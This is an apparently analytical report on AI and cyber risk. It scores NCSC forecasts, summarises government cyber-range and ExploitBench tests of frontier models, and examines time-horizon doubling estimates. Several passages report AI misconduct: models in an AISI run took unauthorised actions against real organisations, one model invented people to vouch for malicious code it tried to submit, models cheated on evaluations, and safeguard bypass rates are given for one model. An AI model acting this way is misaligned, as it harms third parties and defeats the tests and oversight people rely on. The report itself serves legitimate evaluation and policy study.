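| Generative AI amplifies old risks more than it creates new ones (2023) | More likely than not | 2025 | Probably right |
| Political risks become as significant as cyber crime (2023) | None | 2025 | Too vague |
| Another cyber crime replaces ransomware (2024) | Unlikely | End of 2024 | Right: none did |
| AI raises the volume and impact of attacks (2024) | Almost certainly | January 2026 | Too vague, though probably right |
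| More advanced uses of AI in attacks (2024) | Unlikely | End of 2024 | Right, on public evidence |
| Only already capable attackers gain help with malware (2024) | Highly likely | "Near term" | Probably wrong |
| Flaws exploited sooner after disclosure (2025) | Almost certainly | 2027 | Probably right already |
| Fully automated advanced attacks (2025) | Unlikely | 2027 | Too early |
| Critical systems more vulnerable (2025) | Realistic possibility | 2027 | Too vague |
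| Everyone has AI for cyber defence (2025) | Remote chance | 2027 | Too early, but on course to be right |
| Old systems exploited with AI at scale (June 2026) | Likely, or highly likely | 2028 | Too early |
| AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure (November 2026) | Highly likely | 2028 | Too early |
| States routinely use AI in cyber operations (November 2026) | Highly likely | 2028 | Too early |

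The NCSC's best-known forecast, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is one of the hardest to check. The obvious evidence is the NCSC's own count of incidents, which seemed to support the forecast strongly one year but not the next. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC dealt with 429 incidents, of which 204 were "nationally significant", up from 89 a year earlier, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Jarnecki (2025), a researcher at RUSI, noted that "highly significant" incidents, a more serious class, had risen by 50%. In the following year, while models improved enormously, the NCSC supported 337 incidents and rated only 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin.

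Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence about AI's effect. The NCSC counts only incidents serious enough to reach it, which are a small share of all attacks, and one gang's activity over a summer can change the total. More importantly, the forecast was about the difference AI makes, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. Most successful attacks in the latest figures still began with known flaws, stolen passwords or tricking staff, and AI can help with all three without leaving a trace. I expect the forecast is true, but the incident counts can't establish it.

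The forecast that went wrong was about malware. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that human expertise would remain essential to developing it, so any limited help from AI would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. In August 2025, within the two-year forecast period, Anthropic reported that someone with little apparent skill had used its Claude model to build ransomware and was selling it. One case does not refute an 80–90% judgement about attackers in general, but it is what the NCSC had expected not to see. A table in the same assessment conflicts with the text, giving novices a "moderate uplift (from low base)" in malware and exploits and organised criminals only a "minimal" one. The table turned out to be more accurate, but a reader in 2024 could not have known which to believe.

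The NCSC's judgement on fully automated attacks has been correct so far, though by a narrower margin than it probably expected. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work, but the attackers stayed involved, as forecast, and made the main decisions. Tests on cyber ranges show what models could do without people, but only a real attack could settle whether the forecast is right.

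The ransomware forecast for 2028 may be hard to score for a different reason. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that a model helped to write, or one that consults a model while it runs. The forecast is almost certain to come true under the broader first meaning, because so many programmers, including criminals, now write code with AI, but it is much less likely to under the second. Investigators may also be unable to tell from a damaged network who or what wrote the code.

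### Which assumptions failed

The most important failure was an assumption about training data. In 2024 the NCSC expected attackers to need their own high-quality data for advanced work, and thought AI could write malware that evades detection "only if it is trained on quality exploit data". This implied that a few rich states were the main danger. AI developers instead trained general-purpose models that became very good at finding software flaws. Anyone with access to one could benefit without collecting any data, so access became the bottleneck. To its credit, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, but in May 2025 it still expected that only highly capable states could harness AI's full potential in the near term.

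The assumption of no breakthrough is harder to judge. No one announced transformative AI before January 2026, so the assumption formally held. But the NCSC had named a breakthrough as what could overturn its view of malware and newly discovered flaws, and ordinary progress across successive models was enough to overturn it. An analyst watching for a single dramatic event would have missed the change. The NCSC would have done better to base the assumption on something measurable, such as the length of task that models can complete, and to state the level at which it would revise its assessment.

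Even the November 2026 assessment may be out of date before 2028. Within a month, Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models had changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

### The Brier score

Verdicts such as "probably right" ignore how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes this into account. For one yes-or-no forecast it is

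(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event called 30% likely happens, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If an event called 85% likely happens, it is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is worse than that would have done better to shrug.

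The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90% to get people's attention, they expect 0.25, which is no better than if they had said 50%.

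The wording of Horne's June lecture makes a large difference to its score when p is the middle of each yardstick band. If attackers exploit old systems at scale by 2028, "likely" (65%) will score 0.1225 and "highly likely" (85%) will score 0.0225. If they don't, the scores will be 0.4225 and 0.7225.

The NCSC's record is too short and too vague for a meaningful average, as three of its 2024 forecasts show. It called two events "unlikely" (30%), the replacement of ransomware and the more advanced uses of AI. Neither happened, so each forecast scores 0.09. Nobody can check the third forecast, that AI would "almost certainly" (97.5%) increase the volume and impact of attacks. If it was right, it scores 0.0006 and the average of the three is 0.06, which is excellent. If it was wrong, it scores 0.95 and the average is 0.38, much worse than saying 50% every time.

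### How accurate intelligence forecasts usually are

Intelligence analysts have done well where researchers have had enough forecasts to score. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Canadian analysts were very good at both, and their forecasts accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

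The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Analysts may hedge because a confident mistake on an important subject is so painful. If British analysts have the same habit, events they call "highly likely" are slightly more likely than the phrase suggests.

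This result is only limited evidence about AI forecasts. Many of the Canadian analysts' questions were easy, and they mostly forecast political and military events in foreign countries, where a government that survived last year will usually survive this year. AI has few stable patterns of this kind, and a forecaster who expects next year's models to resemble this year's will usually be wrong. The Canadian forecasts were also clear enough to score, unlike many of the NCSC's.

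Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave an average probability of 2.3%, and specialists in AI and related subjects gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, which gives the two groups Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

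## What government tests show about AI and cyberattacks

A government institute can test a new model within a week of its release, whereas a forecast for 2028 can't be checked yet. The 2026 tests leave little doubt that the best models can carry out a long attack on a simulated network without human help. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to an organisation that defends itself.

### The latest results

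The most important recent results concern GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

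Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and published its results on 30 October. It used ExploitBench, a public test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and the testers' software runs it to see how much control it gains. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, while its predecessor GLM-5.2, only two months older, averaged 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose inside the test engine, in seven tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679.

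Irregular, a private testing firm, got a similar impression from a different test. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once, the best result so far for an open-weight model in Irregular's testing.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had done less well in July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts. By then, four closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, had completed the same attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

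Published scores for the newest American models are harder to find. As of 25 November, the blog of AISI, the British institute, had listed no separate report on an American model's cyber capability since its April report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but its public account of those runs described a security incident and gave no success rates. Published scores therefore probably understate what the best models can do now.

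### How an institute tests a model

To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation. The developer can also turn off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that testers measure what the model can do rather than how well the filters work. In May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI has since changed its name to the one in the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the evaluations described here came out under the old name.

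Testers need no such permission for open-weight models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, to check that they had set it up properly. But they started testing Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, and the way the company hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

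Most testing begins with short tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI had 95 of them in the spring, covering skills such as breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. A model can be good at all of these tasks and still be unable to combine them.

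AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. One of them, "The Last Ones", which Kimi K3 completed once, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four separate zones. An attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model has to plan, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes. Testers record how far it gets as well as whether it finishes, so two models that both fail can get different scores.

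Testers also have to decide how much computing to allow, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each run on the range. At advertised prices, a full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. These sums are far smaller than the ransom a criminal gang might demand, so a serious attacker could afford to go well past the limit.

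Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers repeat each run, typically ten times on a range. Ten is not many. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all ten runs is

(1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. If that is Kimi K3's true rate, the testers could easily have never seen it finish, and they would then have published a much more reassuring result. An attacker with ten similar targets would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one, if failed attempts did not alert the others.

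The institute then publishes a summary with average scores, the number of completed attacks and some caveats. Readers rarely see the logs of what the model did, which can be just as important because a score can't show whether the model solved the problem or found a way round it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What changed in spring 2026

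The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 described steady progress in models' cyber abilities. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. The length of the tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

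In April 2026 two models did much better than this trend would have suggested. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of its ranges. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the results were:

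| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

No model, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Anthropic had improved the model between the two tests without renaming it, which creates a problem for a government that regulates or restricts models by name.

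Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates overlap widely, at about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. It is much safer to conclude that both models can sometimes finish an attack that almost no earlier model could.

AISI also ran short of difficult tasks. Its short-task suite had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. When a model gets full marks, the test no longer shows how good it is, which is one reason AISI's estimates of how fast the models are improving have become so uncertain.

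AISI described its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks, and the model starts each attack already inside the network. Getting in may be the hardest part of a real intrusion. AISI wrote that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of comparisons between Chinese and American models. In 2025, according to NIST, it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI then judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

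The Chinese models improved quickly in 2026. For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used ExploitBench and a collection of 285 difficult security puzzles called CTF-Archive. These were the results:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (US) | 57% | 66% |

The ExploitBench column gives the share of milestones each model reached, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. The other column gives the share of puzzles solved. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% puzzle score from a subset of the puzzles.

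GPT-5.5 did best on the puzzles and Mythos Preview did best on the exploits. AISI had found much the same pattern, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on short tasks and Mythos Preview ahead on the range. Neither of AISI's differences is convincing alone, but the pattern is more believable because two institutes found it using different tests.

Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

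UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 later in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2, but never achieved the worst outcome for a victim, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models did this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks, and CAISI gave it about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, 日本時事新聞 reported. This is 61%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview in the July table. The two numbers are comparable only if CAISI scored Mythos Preview the same way as GLM-5.3, by taking the best of three attempts at each task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still places GLM-5.3 behind the closed models.

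CAISI has a mandate to promote American technology abroad as well as to test it, and when it published its 2025 DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary presented them as "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and AISI's separate tests partly support CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2. AISI also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 on its short tasks, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges. Later evidence gives less support to CAISI's finding about cost. By mid-2026, DeepSeek's newest model was by far the cheapest that AISI priced, although it did not get as far on the range as the more expensive ones.

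### How test scores mislead

The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 shows how badly a set-up can understate what a model can do. The model scored 0.61 out of 16, worse than its predecessor. The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. Staff then changed three settings for how the testing software handled the model's written reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. Because they changed all three at once, they could not tell which had mattered most.

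Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already out.

Even without a fault in the test, small choices in the set-up affect the results. Published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 vary from 17.5% to 24%, depending on who ran the test and how. Token limits matter more. AISI found that performance on its cyber range would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. It keeps its much lower limit on short tasks to compare new models with old ones, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do.

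The software around a model, often called a scaffold, also affects how well it performs. It lets the model use tools and divides a long job into parts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. Attackers can spend months improving a scaffold for one purpose. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and CAISI left in place the models' built-in refusals, which a determined attacker would remove.

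Other features of the tests make AI look more dangerous than it may be in practice. "The Last Ones" has no security staff watching the network and no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The range also includes a deliberate route to the end, whereas real companies try to eliminate such routes. In ExploitBench, the model attacks V8 alone, but in a real browser V8 sits inside further layers of protection, so an exploit that works in the test would not by itself give an attacker control of someone's computer.

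The model may also have seen the answers. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and published analyses of them could have been in the training data. Pogorelec reported that when Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source programs, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so not all of these successes depended on it. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

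Test errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different things. Poor settings and low token limits understate what a model can do, while a lack of defences in the test overstates how much damage that ability would cause. GLM-5.3 could be much better at writing exploits than any test has shown and still achieve little against a well-run bank.

### From a test result to a threat

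To get from "a model completed the range" to "companies face a serious new threat", an official needs five steps to hold.

| Step | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Strong |
| It would also work against defended systems | Very little |
| Attackers can get the model | Strong for open-weight models, mixed for closed ones |
| They would choose to use it | Almost none, since tests do not measure intent |
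| Defenders would not adapt in time | Little, and mostly indirect |

There is good evidence that AI models can carry out cyberattacks in tests. Several institutes have found this using different tests, and on ExploitBench the exploit has to run, so a plausible description of an attack earns no points. Memorisation and cheating cast doubt on particular scores, but they are unlikely to explain how models completed a 32-step attack on a private cyber range.

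The second step is the weakest part of the technical case. In spring 2026, AISI announced that it was adding active defences to its tests, but its results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that July still came from ranges without them. Active defences matter because they can turn a model's persistence into a weakness. A model that makes forty break-in attempts in a minute does well on an undefended range, but it would probably set off an alarm on a monitored network.

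AISI accidentally got some evidence about real defenders that July. It was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. This is weak evidence for either side, because although the model failed against an alert human, the exercise wasn't designed to measure how often it would succeed.

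Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and its developer cannot take it back. Running a model of this size requires expensive hardware (CAISI used data-centre chips for GLM-5.2), but attackers can rent or steal it. The Japanese institute mentioned a reported case in which intruders installed an open-weight model on a cloud system they had broken into.

Closed models are harder to judge because the institutes usually test them without the filters that criminals face. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison,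 but the result for the Chinese model is easy to believe because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to write exploits.

Determining whether attackers would use these models requires intelligence gathering and studies of real attacks. For example, a gang that makes good money from stolen passwords may see no reason to learn a new method.

The last step depends on whether attackers act faster than defenders. In ExploitBench, the model gets the vulnerable software and its patch, the official correction that removes the flaw. This makes the task easier, but it also realistically reflects the days after a software maker publishes a patch, when attackers can study it and many users have not installed it yet.

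Defenders also have access to the models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding vulnerabilities helps only once somebody fixes them and users install the fixes. The Japanese institute suggested that companies use test results to help decide which of their own flaws to fix first, but said it had not checked whether this would improve their choices.

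A rough calculation shows how much the weaker steps matter. Take one company over one year, and suppose that each probability below assumes the earlier steps have held. The figures are invented:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.049

The chance of a successful attack of this kind is then about 5%. Another impressive result on an undefended range would raise it only to 5.4%, even if that result made the first step certain. The chance would double to almost 10% if a test with proper defences raised the estimate for the second step from 0.3 to 0.6. Governments would therefore learn more from one good test on a defended network than from several more completions of "The Last Ones".

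A 5% chance of a successful attack during the year looks different to a minister than to a company director. Each company has a 95% chance of escaping one, but among 100 companies in this position, about five would be successfully attacked.

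## How timescales such as "months, not years" are worked out

Even a perfect test on a defended network would show only what a model can do on the day of the test. To say when organisations will face such attacks, officials also need to estimate how fast the leading models improve, how long a capability takes to reach a given group of attackers (the diffusion lag), and how long defenders need to fix or replace their systems. Official texts often do not distinguish between these three estimates.

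In May 2026 AISI wrote that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling "on the order of months, not years". A month later the Five Eyes officials used almost the same words for the time left before a transformation of attack and defence. AISI was describing the speed of past progress, and a capability that doubles every few months can still be years away from a level that matters.

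### How AISI measures improvement

AISI tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. AISI took the method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

AISI first assigns each of its short cyber tasks a length, meaning the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model then attempts the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. Because models usually do worse on longer tasks, AISI can estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

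METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual way of doing this, which is to fit a logistic curve. One way to write it is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + (x/h₅₀)^β)

where P(x) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time x, h₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

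AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is a measure of how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much sooner. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

AISI then takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

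h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. AISI called this an "estimated upper bound" in its December report, meaning that progress might be faster. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

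### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a government worries about models that can complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, and 30 is about 4.9 doublings, since 2^4.9 ≈ 30. The time needed is

t = d × log₂(30) ≈ 4.9d

| Doubling time | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 39 months |
| 5.0 months | 25 months |
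| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 23 months |
| 4.1 months | 20 months |

AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, which is a reassuringly narrow range. But AISI revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 in about three months, and that revision brings the date of the eight-hour horizon forward by 16 months. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release, the date moves from around the start of 2029 to the late summer of 2027.

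Both doubling times are "months, not years", and both put the eight-hour horizon roughly two to three years after the starting point.

The timescale depends heavily on how much computing the models can use. AISI's later *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, put the 80% horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is two doublings short of the eight-hour threshold. With 50 million tokens the horizon was roughly 14 hours, so the best models had already passed the threshold.

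The higher limit also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the 50-million-token limit. If that held for the whole period since late 2024, the 4.7-month doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and 4.9 doublings would take 14 months instead of 23.

Longer tasks need far more computing. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it holds back the newest models most because they are the ones that could have finished those tasks. A well-funded attacker faces no such limit, so the higher figures are probably more relevant for threat assessment. AISI kept the low limit because without it, success rates on its tasks were too high to calculate a horizon.

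### Weak points in the trend

The long end of AISI's scale depends on the six tasks of eight hours or more that Mythos Preview solved every time, and AISI timed few people on them. Its longest task was 12 hours, at least in May, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Similarly, METR (2026) reported in January that it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The effect of a timing error depends on which tasks it affects. If AISI overestimated every expert time by a factor of two, each model's true horizon would be half the published one. The doubling time would stay the same, but models would reach a given threshold one doubling, or 4.7 months, later than projected. If AISI overestimated only the times for long tasks, recent progress would also look faster than it was, because only recent models can do those tasks. METR thinks its own human times are probably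 too long, because the contractors it timed knew less about each task than someone who does the same work in their day job.

A model with full marks on all six long tasks could have a horizon of 12 hours or 100 hours, so the uncertainty ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have very high upper bounds.

The formula treats every doubling of task length as equally hard, which may be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

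In the worked example, only the first of the five doublings, from 16 minutes to 32, is mostly in the easy stretch, so a trend measured while models were crossing that stretch would predict the eight-hour horizon too early. But Fithian studied software tasks, and on AISI's cyber tasks the April models beat the trend at the lengths where his result would suggest a slowdown.

Progress also need not be exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so these data cannot rule out a later slowdown. AISI calls its own exponential an imperfect model and "not a future prediction".

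### What other estimates add

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate for cyberattack skills using METR's method and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. METR's own tasks are mostly in software engineering. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, gives 5.5 months for closed models, also using METR data.

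| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software | 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.0–4.2 months |
| Mozilla, from METR's results | Software, closed models | Not stated | 5.5 months |

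A doubling time of four to six months on well-defined tasks is a fair summary of these recent estimates. All of them use METR's method and many of the same models, so they are less independent than they look, and a flaw in the method would affect them all.

METR has since tried to measure work that is harder to mark. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found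 none of the results useful. This difference matters for cyberattacks because some parts of an attack are easy to check, such as whether an exploit runs, while others take judgement, such as deciding which company will pay.

The doubling time may also be shrinking because developers use AI to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

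METR did not measure cyber horizons in that assessment, but applying the range to the worked example shows how much an acceleration would shorten the timescale. An acceleration by a factor of 2 would cut the 23 months to just under 12. A factor of 1.1 would give about 21 months, and a factor of 2.9 would give about 8.

### How ministers used the figure

Ministers made the shorter doubling time public before AISI had explained it. On 15 April 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously.

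AISI's measurement was much narrower than this. It tracked the length of certain self-contained cyber tasks that models could complete at a fixed success rate, and this length, called the time horizon, had doubled. "Capabilities" in general have no unit, so they cannot double, and a model with twice the time horizon is not twice as dangerous. The letter was about cyber security, which helped readers somewhat in interpreting the claim, but they could not look up the method until AISI published it in May.

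The source of the four-month figure is also unclear. AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months, which rounds to five. Ministers may have had a newer internal estimate that included Mythos Preview, or they may have used AISI's software estimate of 4.0 to 4.2 months.

Kendall (2026) went further in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the think tank RUSI on 28 April. She did not tie the trend to cyber tasks, and she told the audience to "extrapolate this trend". By the end of 2027, she said, AI would complete in hours what currently took software engineers weeks. This prediction sets a date for a particular threshold, but AISI said in its May post that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any such threshold.

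Her arithmetic works under some assumptions. The speech came 20 months before the end of 2027, which allows five doublings at four months each, or a 32-fold increase. Mozilla's report gives Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from that February, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The model's 80% horizon would be three hours if β were 1. The table shows how each horizon would grow.

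| Doubling time | Growth in 20 months | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32-fold | 384 hours | 96 hours |
| 4.7 months | 19-fold | 229 hours | 57 hours |
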